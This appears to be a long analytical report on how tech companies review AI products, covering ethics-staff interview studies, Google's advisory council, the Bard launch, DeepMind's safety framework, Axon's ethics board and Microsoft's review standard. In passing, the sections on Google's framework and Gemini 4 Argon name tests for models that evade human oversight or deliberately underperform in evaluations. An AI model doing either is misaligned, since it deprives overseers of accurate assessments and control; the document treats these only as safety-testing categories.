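The first AI ethics staff rarely had the rank of the leading privacy officers. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large technology companies with a base in California for *Owning Ethics* (2019), most of whom had some responsibility for ethics. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked without a team. Ali, Christin and colleagues reported 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). All three studies predate companies' safety frameworks, so they are best read as a history of how advisory work operated.

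Staff without authority had to persuade their colleagues. One ethics worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness", learned each team's jargon and offered to help make a better product. Another found out who was influential in a team and got that person to come and hear the results. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, one interviewee sent screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to influential coworkers. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

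Software engineers with no ethics role used similar tactics. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them, few of whom worked for the largest technology companies. One machine-learning researcher, worried about a system that would identify people by their faces, told managers that the team was too small to build it, and so steered the project towards the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person.

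This kind of persuasion works best when the company already has a reason to change. One engineer reported a fault in crane simulation software shortly after several well-known crane accidents, and the company investigated and found a data-entry error. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to the lending itself, because the only remedy was to close the business. Advisers who rely on persuasion will therefore have more success with faults that embarrass the company than with harms it profits from.

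Ethics staff focused on teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the rest. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team and that fairness problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is too small to prove much, but the answers fit the view that advice often fails because advisers never see the risky product.

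### Deadlines, targets and reorganisations

Product managers controlled the time and money for ethics work, and executives set launch dates partly to impress investors. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, close to launch, when any serious recommendation meant a delay. One former employee told Ali and colleagues that nobody was hostile but everyone felt pressure to get the product out. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Early consultations went better because teams could still change direction.

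Ethics staff also had to make their case with numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that slowing the platform down would cost less than the harm it was causing. The evidence had to be strong enough to predict the future, and the intern never saw anyone produce it. The default was to carry on, so the burden of proof fell on the people who were worried, as it did on the evening before the Challenger launch.

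Some of the difficulty came from the lack of a written standard. Engineers who tried tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no answer. A threshold would have given these engineers a definite target, but it might also have encouraged them to stop once they reached it. Metcalf and colleagues warn that checklists can create an illusion that ethics "has been done". Some of the people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed thought a checklist could bring a product to the attention of an expert who would then ask harder questions, though they did not expect it to fix the product by itself.

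The influence of ethics staff depended on personal relationships, so a reorganisation could destroy it. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects colleagues had already tried. Staff who had spent months winning over a manager had to start again with the next one.

### What it cost the staff

The volunteers in the study by Rakova and colleagues sometimes risked their careers to investigate possible bias in models about to be deployed. Many had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. In several cases the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had produced results. Some interviewees had left their organisations before the researchers submitted their paper in October 2020.

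One person who had started a company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to have to become the whistle-blower if a problem surfaced close to a launch, and he saw no protection for anyone in that position. He also thought people in AI ethics jobs were often too junior to tell a team to cancel its product. The researchers found that the pressure could be worst for people from marginalised backgrounds, who often felt the strongest duty to speak up.

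Widder and colleagues describe a consultant who noticed that rounding the coordinates of properties would wrongly deny some people insurance. The consultant proposed flagging borderline cases for a further check, but the client refused, the consultant's manager threatened dismissal, and the consultant quit. The same person, who left several jobs over such concerns, described vomiting in the car park before work. Some clients cancelled projects after a crucial engineer quit, but other companies hired a replacement.

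Savings, few debts and supportive parents made it easier for engineers to object. Dependants made it harder, as did work visas that would force them to leave the country if they did not quickly find another job. Under an advisory arrangement, whether a company hears a serious objection may depend on whether the person who noticed the problem can risk losing their job.

### Whether required review changed this

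Many staff wanted review to be mandatory. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed imagined a future in which a new feature could not launch without a responsible AI review. At a separate workshop, several groups asked for an absolute veto over AI systems. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed already worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. They generally liked the arrangement, and one said it caught things that would otherwise have been missed. That is encouraging, but it is the opinion of a small minority in a small sample.

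Earlier interviewees said that teams ignored them. Required steps became more common in the later studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, and some practitioners in those studies say that they have too little time to review work properly. These complaints do not show whether advisory or compliance models catch more problems.

Recent surveys also do not settle whether compulsory review changes what companies launch. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) asked 217 software practitioners how far they felt able to reduce ethical problems, which measures their confidence, not the effect of a review. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported on a 2024 survey of 421 developers that researchers in Oslo analysed. Over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, but developers could regret a project whether it had passed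 every review or never been reviewed. A better test would follow the same teams before and after their company made review compulsory and count the launches that changed, much as Kalev and colleagues followed workplaces that adopted diversity measures.

### Who agrees to talk

Interviews are good evidence of how people experience a review and how they get around it, but not of how common those experiences and workarounds are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain 25 interviews, and four of the people they interviewed refused to be recorded. Many who declined an interview cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the people with the most serious cases may be the least free to describe them.

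Recruitment also biased the studies in opposite directions. Widder and colleagues looked for people who had had an ethical concern, so engineers whose companies had given them no cause for concern had little reason to respond. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for leaders, and say they did not intend their results to apply to companies in general. These choices must account for some of the contrast between confident privacy chiefs and discouraged ethics staff.

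Interviewees also have interests of their own. A privacy chief who praises a company's programme is praising their own work, and an ethics employee who says the team needs a veto is asking for more power. Either may be right, and records of what reviewers recommended and what the company then did would help to check their claims. But Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure does not show how many other recommendations the companies accepted, or whether the rejected ones would have prevented any harm.

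## Google's ethics council, its ethics researchers and the Bard launch

Google published AI principles in June 2018 and set up several bodies to apply them. Some could only advise, while others could refuse a project. Reporters and Google executives have described some of these bodies' decisions with names and dates, details that interviews with anonymous ethics staff rarely include.

### The council that lasted nine days

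On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would consider difficult questions that arose under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, listed the members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). They were the economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the engineer Dyan Gibbens, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

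The Japan Times (2019) reported that the council would make recommendations to Google and to other companies and researchers. This was a pure form of the advisory model, since the announcement gave members no right to see a product before launch and did not oblige Google to respond to their recommendations.

On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views, as Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*. The letter had 2,476 signatories, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019). The employees argued that AI's harms follow historical patterns of discrimination, and that people from vulnerable communities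 should therefore be at the centre of decisions about the technology. Walker had presented the choice of members as a way to get diverse perspectives. Acquisti stepped down, saying publicly that the council was not the right forum for this work, according to Business Insider.

Google ended the council on 4 April. In a note added to the original announcement, it said the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

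Google's council closed before any product reached it, so the episode doesn't show whether Google would have taken its advice. A dispute over one member was enough to end the council, which suggests that a body without powers depends heavily on its members' standing. It isn't clear that binding power would have helped, and it might have made the fight over membership fiercer. By contrast, the outside ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, lasted long enough to give advice, which the company rejected.

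### The blocked research paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues warned in a paper that large language models, the systems that now power chatbots, could produce abusive or discriminatory language. Google blocked the paper's publication. Gebru left in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021.

Google and the researchers gave conflicting accounts of the departures. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper left out relevant research. Dean also said Gebru had set conditions for staying and Google had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said Google had fired her. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications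 Today, describes both Gebru and Mitchell as "pushed out". According to the report, Gebru had criticised the company's diversity efforts, and Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. Mitchell told the newspaper she had been trying to help Google release products responsibly and avoid regulation.

The formula of reach, detection and action does not fit this case well, because the researchers were not reviewing a launch. They detected a problem in the kind of system on which Google later built Bard, its first public chatbot. If the paper was sound, Google failed at action, because managers suppressed the warning instead of responding to it, but if Dean was right about the paper's quality, they exercised ordinary editorial control by refusing to approve it. Either way, Google lost two of the people whose job was to find such problems.

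Researchers who stayed at Google had reason to be careful. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. In it, former Google researcher Nyalleng Moorosi recalled "a scary time". Google put its responsible AI staff under Marian Croak, a vice-president who promised to double the ethics team, but one former employee said that managers routinely discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work". In 2022 Google's reviewers asked the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi for substantial changes to a paper on the security and privacy risks of the largest models. He refused, published it through a French university and later resigned, citing "research censorship". Episodes like these probably make later reviews less likely to detect problems, though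 nobody has measured by how much.

Google required ethics reviews for research papers and little else, two employees told Bloomberg. Reviews of most products were voluntary, so a paper warning about a technology had to pass a review even if a product using that technology did not.

### The Bard evaluation

Google had built chatbots well before ChatGPT but kept them from the public. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to the Times report in Communications Today. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that executives repeatedly refused requests from two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, to let outsiders use their chatbot.

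After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation group that applied the AI principles, told the group that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Child safety would still need 100%, but Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness. Releasing products faster doesn't make unfair answers less harmful, so this was a change in how much risk Google would accept.

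Walker, meanwhile, met the Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of senior executives and engineers that ruled on sensitive AI projects. In a recording the Times reviewed, Gennai recalled Walker telling the panel, "This is the company priority." Walker then asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

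Employees who tested Bard soon found faults. One reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they recommended blocking the release.

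Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai then overruled the evaluation, whereas the Times's sources said that Gennai changed the document, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023.

Gennai told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that senior leaders from product, research and business had received the analysis and chosen a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Gennai also argued that review steps for demos were not typical, a claim that an anonymous Google source crudely dismissed in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. In November 2023 Elizabeth Reid, a vice-president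 of search, denied in testimony at Google's antitrust trial that the company had rushed Bard out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023).

Reviewers examined Bard and saw a problem, so if the launch was too risky, Google failed to act on that problem. Google can reply that it did act, by limiting the launch and adding safeguards. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors, and they may have been right.

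The published accounts do not settle a more important question, whether the senior leaders saw the recommendation to stop. If they read it and went ahead, this was an ordinary override for which they were plainly responsible. If Gennai had removed it, they may have decided without knowing that two reviewers objected, much as the officials who approved Challenger's launch never heard about the engineers' dispute. A company could avoid this doubt, with little delay to a launch, by letting managers attach a disagreement to a reviewer's finding but not edit the finding itself.

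According to Gennai, labeling Bard an "experiment" took away the reviewers' say over the launch. Whoever chose that label therefore had power over the review, just as whoever assigns the risk scores at NVIDIA has power over the review there.

### Projects that Google's committees refused

Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other businesses, required ethics reviews of its customer deals and new products. In September 2020, a financial firm wanted Google Cloud's help using AI to decide whom to lend to. The unit expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal in October, according to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a reprint of a Reuters report. The committee concluded that a system trained on past data could repeat past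 discrimination. It then barred all deals related to creditworthiness until research on unfair bias had advanced enough.

That committee was called Lemonaid. *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* (Kahn, 2022) describes how it divided the work with a second committee. The company-wide review council handled some of the most sensitive questions.

| Body | What it examined | What it or Google held back |
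|---|---|---|
| Lemonaid | Systems that a particular customer wanted | Credit decisions; a tool to judge callers' stress from their voice and breathing |
| Iced Tea | General tools that many customers could use | Google was wary of software to check factory workers' safety equipment, which could also serve surveillance |
| Advanced Technology Review Council | Sensitive projects across Google | New services that read emotions |

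The review council reasoned that people in different cultures attach different feelings to the same facial expressions. After the council's ruling, Iced Tea also reconsidered a 2015 service that sorted photographs of people by expression. Google had announced in December 2018 that its cloud business would not sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

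These accounts come mostly from executives who ran the reviews and had an interest in describing their successes. They omit how many projects the committees approved and what became of those projects. Even so, the lending decision is good evidence that an internal review can stop a profitable project, because the committee voted on a specific proposal and its decision held.

The committee's formal power may not fully explain why the outcome differed from Bard's, because the stakes differed too. Refusing one bank's request meant giving up a possible market, while refusing Bard would have meant defying the chief executive's main priority. The review council had the authority to hold back emotion-reading services in 2020, but less than three years later Google's top lawyer was urging it to cooperate. A veto therefore seems to work best on projects that top executives are willing to give up.

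Google's earlier caution also had drawbacks. One former employee said that engineers had found it so hard to use Google's most advanced models that they often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbot, saw some positive changes in the code red. If Meena would have done little harm, holding it back was a needless delay, of the kind a strict review can be expected to cause.

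### Who approves a model now

Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, first published a safety framework in May 2024. The fourth version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated 17 April 2026. Its main capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. The 2026 version added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for weapons and for models that might be able to evade human oversight.

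Before a new frontier model's first outside release, staff normally test how close it comes to each threshold. If it has reached one, they add safeguards such as monitoring or user verification, try to defeat those safeguards, and write an assessment of the remaining risk. For a critical level they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before the release. Internal deployment needs the same approval only for the thresholds on AI research and evading oversight, and only if Google considers the use high-risk.

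The framework does not identify the governance function. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months earlier, names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". This forum is presumably the governance function, or part of it. Applications built on the models go through separate launch reviews. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council has an advisory role, making recommendations on the long-term development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), while the Launch Review forum can refuse a release.

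Neither document specifies who sits on the forum, how it votes or who can overrule it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, welcomes the new lower thresholds but objects that the governance section does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. This matters because the problem with Bard was a disagreement between reviewers and their manager. If product executives dominate the forum, it could follow every step and still repeat the Bard decision.

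The written standard also leaves room for judgement. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. Google may also consider what rival models already offer when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If a public model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google's release may add little danger. That reasoning is sound for one release, but if every developer used it, the least careful company's safeguards would become the standard for all of them.

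Google can also move its alert thresholds, which warn that a model may be nearing a critical level, if it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable. Sometimes this will correct a threshold that was set too low. But NASA's engineers also had a technical justification each time they widened the range of acceptable O-ring damage. Outsiders would need the record of each change to tell a justified correction from a gradual loosening of standards.

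### Late safety reports and a restricted release

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it describes a model's limits and safety testing. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. A short card followed about three weeks later, and critics complained that it gave too little detail to judge the testing. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, over six weeks after the public gained access, Google promised a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series was generally available.

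In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments on openness that it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The dispute was about what Google had made public, and it does not establish a failure of reach, detection or action. Google may have tested the model thoroughly and published late. Even so, the delay prevented outsiders from challenging the testing before people began using the model. As with Bard, the label "experimental" had postponed a step that would otherwise have applied.

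Google reported more promptly on the safety of its next major model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) accompanied the launch that November and explained why Google considered the model safe to deploy. State and EU laws have since made some publication of this kind mandatory.

On 30 September 2026 Google went further and withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Google's long public assessment, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), followed in October. It covers misuse, loss of control, outside safety testing and whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. It also covers the automation of AI research, where Google found no significant overall acceleration. Google may rely partly on evidence about its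 own rate of progress for the automation threshold, and outsiders can hardly check that evidence.

A working launch review should sometimes narrow a release because of safety concerns. It is unclear, though, whether the Launch Review forum insisted on the restriction or executives had already decided on it.

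## Axon's ethics board and its resignations

Axon sells Taser electric-shock weapons and body cameras to police. In 2018 it set up an outside ethics board that could only advise, like the council Google closed after nine days. Axon's board lasted four years, during which the company followed its advice on one important product and disregarded it on another.

### Access without a veto

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the board's role was to advise on AI products that Axon was considering or developing, "not to formally approve particular products". By June 2019 the board had eleven members with backgrounds in AI, privacy, law, civil liberties and policing. Axon chose the first members, who suggested later ones for the board to ratify. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some declined the money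 or gave it to charity. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law that organised the board's work. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

The board had much better access than most of the ethics staff researchers have interviewed. Axon promised to involve it early, showed it unreleased products and had engineers answer its written questions. The chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended its meetings. Employees could take ethical concerns to a board member who acted as an ombudsperson. The members reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused them information, although they once learned of a product shortly before they were due to discuss it.

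Members could also speak publicly about a product once Axon had made it public. Their non-disclosure agreements covered products in development, and members had to keep what they knew confidential if Axon dropped a product before production. The public could therefore learn that the board had objected to something Axon was selling, but would not normally hear that it had talked Axon out of an idea. When Axon created the board, it promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update.

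Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited to join its ethics board declined, some because of the non-disclosure agreements. More than 40 civil rights, technology and other groups protested when the board started work, as Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*. They urged the board to advise against real-time face recognition on body cameras, according to the digital rights group EFF.

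### The 2019 advice on face recognition

The board spent much of its first year on face matching, which compares a face on camera with a database of known people. It considered three possible uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a police most-wanted list.

In June 2019 the board concluded that face matching was too unreliable for body cameras. Developers could advertise 99% accuracy under good conditions, but a body camera moves and often films in poor light. The software also made more errors with women, young people and people of colour. A false match might lead an officer to expect a confrontation with an innocent person. The board advised Axon not to use face matching until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. At that point, the board said, it would consider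 whether any use was ethical.

Axon agreed. Smith said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", citing "serious ethical concerns" as well as technical limits, according to Complex.

This was a modest success. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product, so the company gave up a future option rather than cancelling a launch. The members later said, in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), that their influence had led Axon to withdraw a new software tool that collected data from social media. This would be a more substantial success, since withdrawing an existing tool is closer to stopping a launch, but the members had an interest in presenting their work as effective.

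### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, a plan to mount Tasers on drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the year of discussion that followed. A Taser reaches 25 feet (about 8 metres) at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser close enough without endangering an officer. The board decided to assess only this use, which members found the most persuasive.

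They drafted safeguards for a pilot. A human would have to decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Local legislators would have to authorise the drones, and Axon could disable the drones of any customer that misused them.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even with all its safeguards. The four members in favour thought the drones could substantially reduce killings by police, which numbered over a thousand a year in the United States, and that the safeguards justified a trial in a few cities. The eight against took that benefit seriously but doubted that police would follow the rules. The country has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, officers rarely pay damages themselves, and many officers dismissed by one agency find work at another.

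On 24 May a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It proposed installing them in schools and other public places, where remote operators would fly them using surveillance cameras. Smith compared them to fire sprinklers. He wanted to make the technology "a reality" while starting a public discussion of how to introduce it ethically, as Barrett (2022) reported in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*.

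The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and for years it had warned Axon against real-time surveillance. Members also thought the plan impractical because mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone would have to get through closed doors. Axon told them about the announcement only shortly before making it. "I begged Rick not to go public", Friedman recalled in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

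Nine of the twelve members resigned. At least one of them must have voted for the pilot, since only eight members had voted against it. In their statement, the nine wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only", had seen Axon reject their advice before, and had understood that it might run the pilot against their recommendation. But Axon had now announced a much wider plan and broken its promise to consult them first. "We have lost faith in Axon’s ability to be a responsible partner," they wrote.

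The board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters about the nine resignations, according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). Smith then announced on 5 June that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback". PBS (2022) reported that Smith said the project's announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation". He told Police Magazine that a school drone was "an idea, not a product".

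Axon never brought the school plan, the riskiest version of the product, to the board, so a veto over the projects Axon chose to submit would not have stopped it. The board would also have needed a rule barring Axon from announcing a weapon before the board had reviewed that particular use. Axon did bring the narrower pilot to the board, but went public before members could explain their objections to it.

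### A new council and a trial in Edmonton

In September 2022 Axon merged what remained of the board with a community panel to form the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council (TMCnet, 2022). Axon describes the council as independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice-president led it. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council advises on "a limited number of early stage products per year". The Markup found no public reports by the council in 2023, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website. Axon has since published a report on the council's work in 2023. For 2024 it instead published a company report that also covers its own staff's work.

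Axon did not abandon armed drones. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale, and that interest was highest in areas of public safety where the drones could save the lives of officers and the public.

Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on the body cameras of up to 50 officers. It was the first such trial of Axon's cameras anywhere, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 with serious warrants, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado. Officers did not learn of any matches while on patrol,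 and trained staff reviewed them later.

Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon had found an agency willing to go ahead and was proceeding without enough public debate or outside testing. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and show that the technology had improved since 2019. Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He said the technology had become significantly more accurate in the laboratory, and that testing it in real conditions would show which safeguards it needed.

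Smith's argument has some merit. The old board had insisted on judging face recognition under real conditions, and no officer in this trial could stop someone because of a false match. But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so the software seems not to meet the board's condition that it work equally well for everyone. The board had also meant to decide for itself whether any use was ethical once the technology met its conditions, but with the board gone, Axon made that judgement alone.

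A legally required privacy review did not delay the trial either. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's assessment on 2 December, the day before the cameras went live, and the commissioner's office warned that it had not approved the trial. According to Biometric Update, the police answered that the rules required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for a response. On that reading, the review was mandatory but only advisory.

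In April 2026 CBC News obtained documents identifying the software's supplier as Corsight AI, an Israeli company. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* adds that a fault had stopped the matching for a week and that police had asked to extend the trial into January. Edmonton's police commission, which oversees the force, had reviewed the plan in September 2025 without objecting, and expected a report before any further step. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that the privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project in mid-April. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the project probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. Biometric Update reported that in July Ottawa's police board approved a plan to buy Axon cameras without built-in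 face recognition.

### Where the board's influence came from

Axon accepted the board's advice on face recognition in 2019 but disregarded its advice on drones in 2022, and the quality of the advice does not explain the difference. The board spent about a year on each question and had a subcommittee study both. Its members agreed about face recognition but split over drones, which may have made the second recommendation easier to dismiss. Axon also had more to give up in 2022. It had no face-matching product to cancel, whereas Smith had been promoting Taser drones since at least 2019, when he published a book in which one prevents a shooting at a daycare centre. Similarly, Google's committees stopped a lending project but did not stop Bard, which was the chief executive's priority.

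The right to publish probably helped in 2019. The board released its findings and asked Axon to respond publicly. Axon remained free to sell face matching, but its own advisers had publicly called the technology unreliable and biased. The company then kept it off its cameras for over six years, more than three of them after the board had collapsed, so a public commitment may have restrained Axon even without the advisers. But Motorola Solutions, a rival the board did not advise, also held back from using body cameras to identify people this way, so the technology's unpopularity may have mattered more than the board's report.

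The board could not use publication to restrain Axon in the same way in 2022, because it had only begun to write its report when Smith announced the school drones. Former members published their reasons in January 2023, seven months after the pause. Smith would have found it harder to pre-empt a brief public verdict released right after the vote. But under the non-disclosure agreements, the board would have needed Axon's consent to release one, because Axon had not yet announced the product.

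The resignations are the most likely to have changed a decision, since the pause came three days after the announcement and just after news of the resignations broke. But one critic told Gizmodo that it had also taken "a massive public outcry", and the timing does not show how much each contributed. Smith had made the announcement despite members' pleas and the prospect of losing the board, and after the resignations Axon paused the plan but did not cancel it.

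Members can use a threat of resignation only once. If they resign, they lose their access to unreleased products and their say in later decisions, and the company chooses their successors. If they threaten to resign and then stay, the company has less reason to believe them next time. Resigning one at a time attracts less attention and leaves fewer critics on the board. Members therefore have reason to save the threat for the worst case and tolerate smaller defeats, as Axon's board did, and a company that understands this can safely ignore them on smaller issues.

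Resigning was easier for Axon's advisers, most of whom had careers elsewhere, than it would be for an engineer whose salary or visa depends on the company. Publishing criticism comes closer than resigning to replacing a veto, because members can criticise one product and stay to review the next. But it can prevent a launch only if the company must wait for the advisers to publish before announcing the product.

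## Microsoft's move from an advisory committee to required review

Like Axon, Microsoft began with an advisory body, but Microsoft's advisers were its own employees. It kept the committee and later added an office to run reviews, a written standard and a duty to report risky projects. Its history gives some idea of what required review adds to advice.

### From Aether to a written standard

Microsoft set up the Aether committee in 2017. Its researchers, engineers and policy experts advised the company's leaders on AI. In April 2018 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft research director who helped lead the committee, told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that "significant sales have been cut off" because of its work, according to the news site GeekWire. He did not name the customers.

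The committee could not refuse a project itself. Microsoft's training course *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an early version of the process. An employee reported a worrying project to a "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who acted as a link to the central reviewers. The champion gathered the facts and looked for a similar past case. If there was none, an Aether working group discussed the project and recommended what to do. The hardest cases went to the full committee, which advised senior executives, who then decided. This was still the advisory model, but it gave employees a regular way to raise concerns with senior executives, which most of the ethics staff in the interview studies lacked.

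In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, trains staff and reviews high-risk cases. The office worked with other teams on the first Responsible AI Standard that year, and Microsoft published the second version in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). The Standard requires every team building an AI system to assess its likely effects on people and to get the assessment approved before development starts. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

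Two features make the Standard less strict than it sounds. Each division's compliance process determines who reviews an ordinary assessment, so the central office sees only the riskier projects. Teams also set their own release criteria for many of the Standard's goals. If a system misses its criteria for human oversight, for example, the team must agree with the reviewers on a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed", but the Standard does not require the team to delay the launch.

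Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version adds requirements for particular cases, such as AI agents and emotionally sensitive conversations. It also covers, for the first time, AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies, including those that only its employees use. This partly closes the gap left by rules that apply only to public releases.

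### How a sensitive use gets reviewed

Higher-stakes projects go through a separate process called Sensitive Uses, which began under Aether and moved to the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) says employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, risk significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides who gets health care first would qualify, as would cameras that might discourage people from gathering in public.

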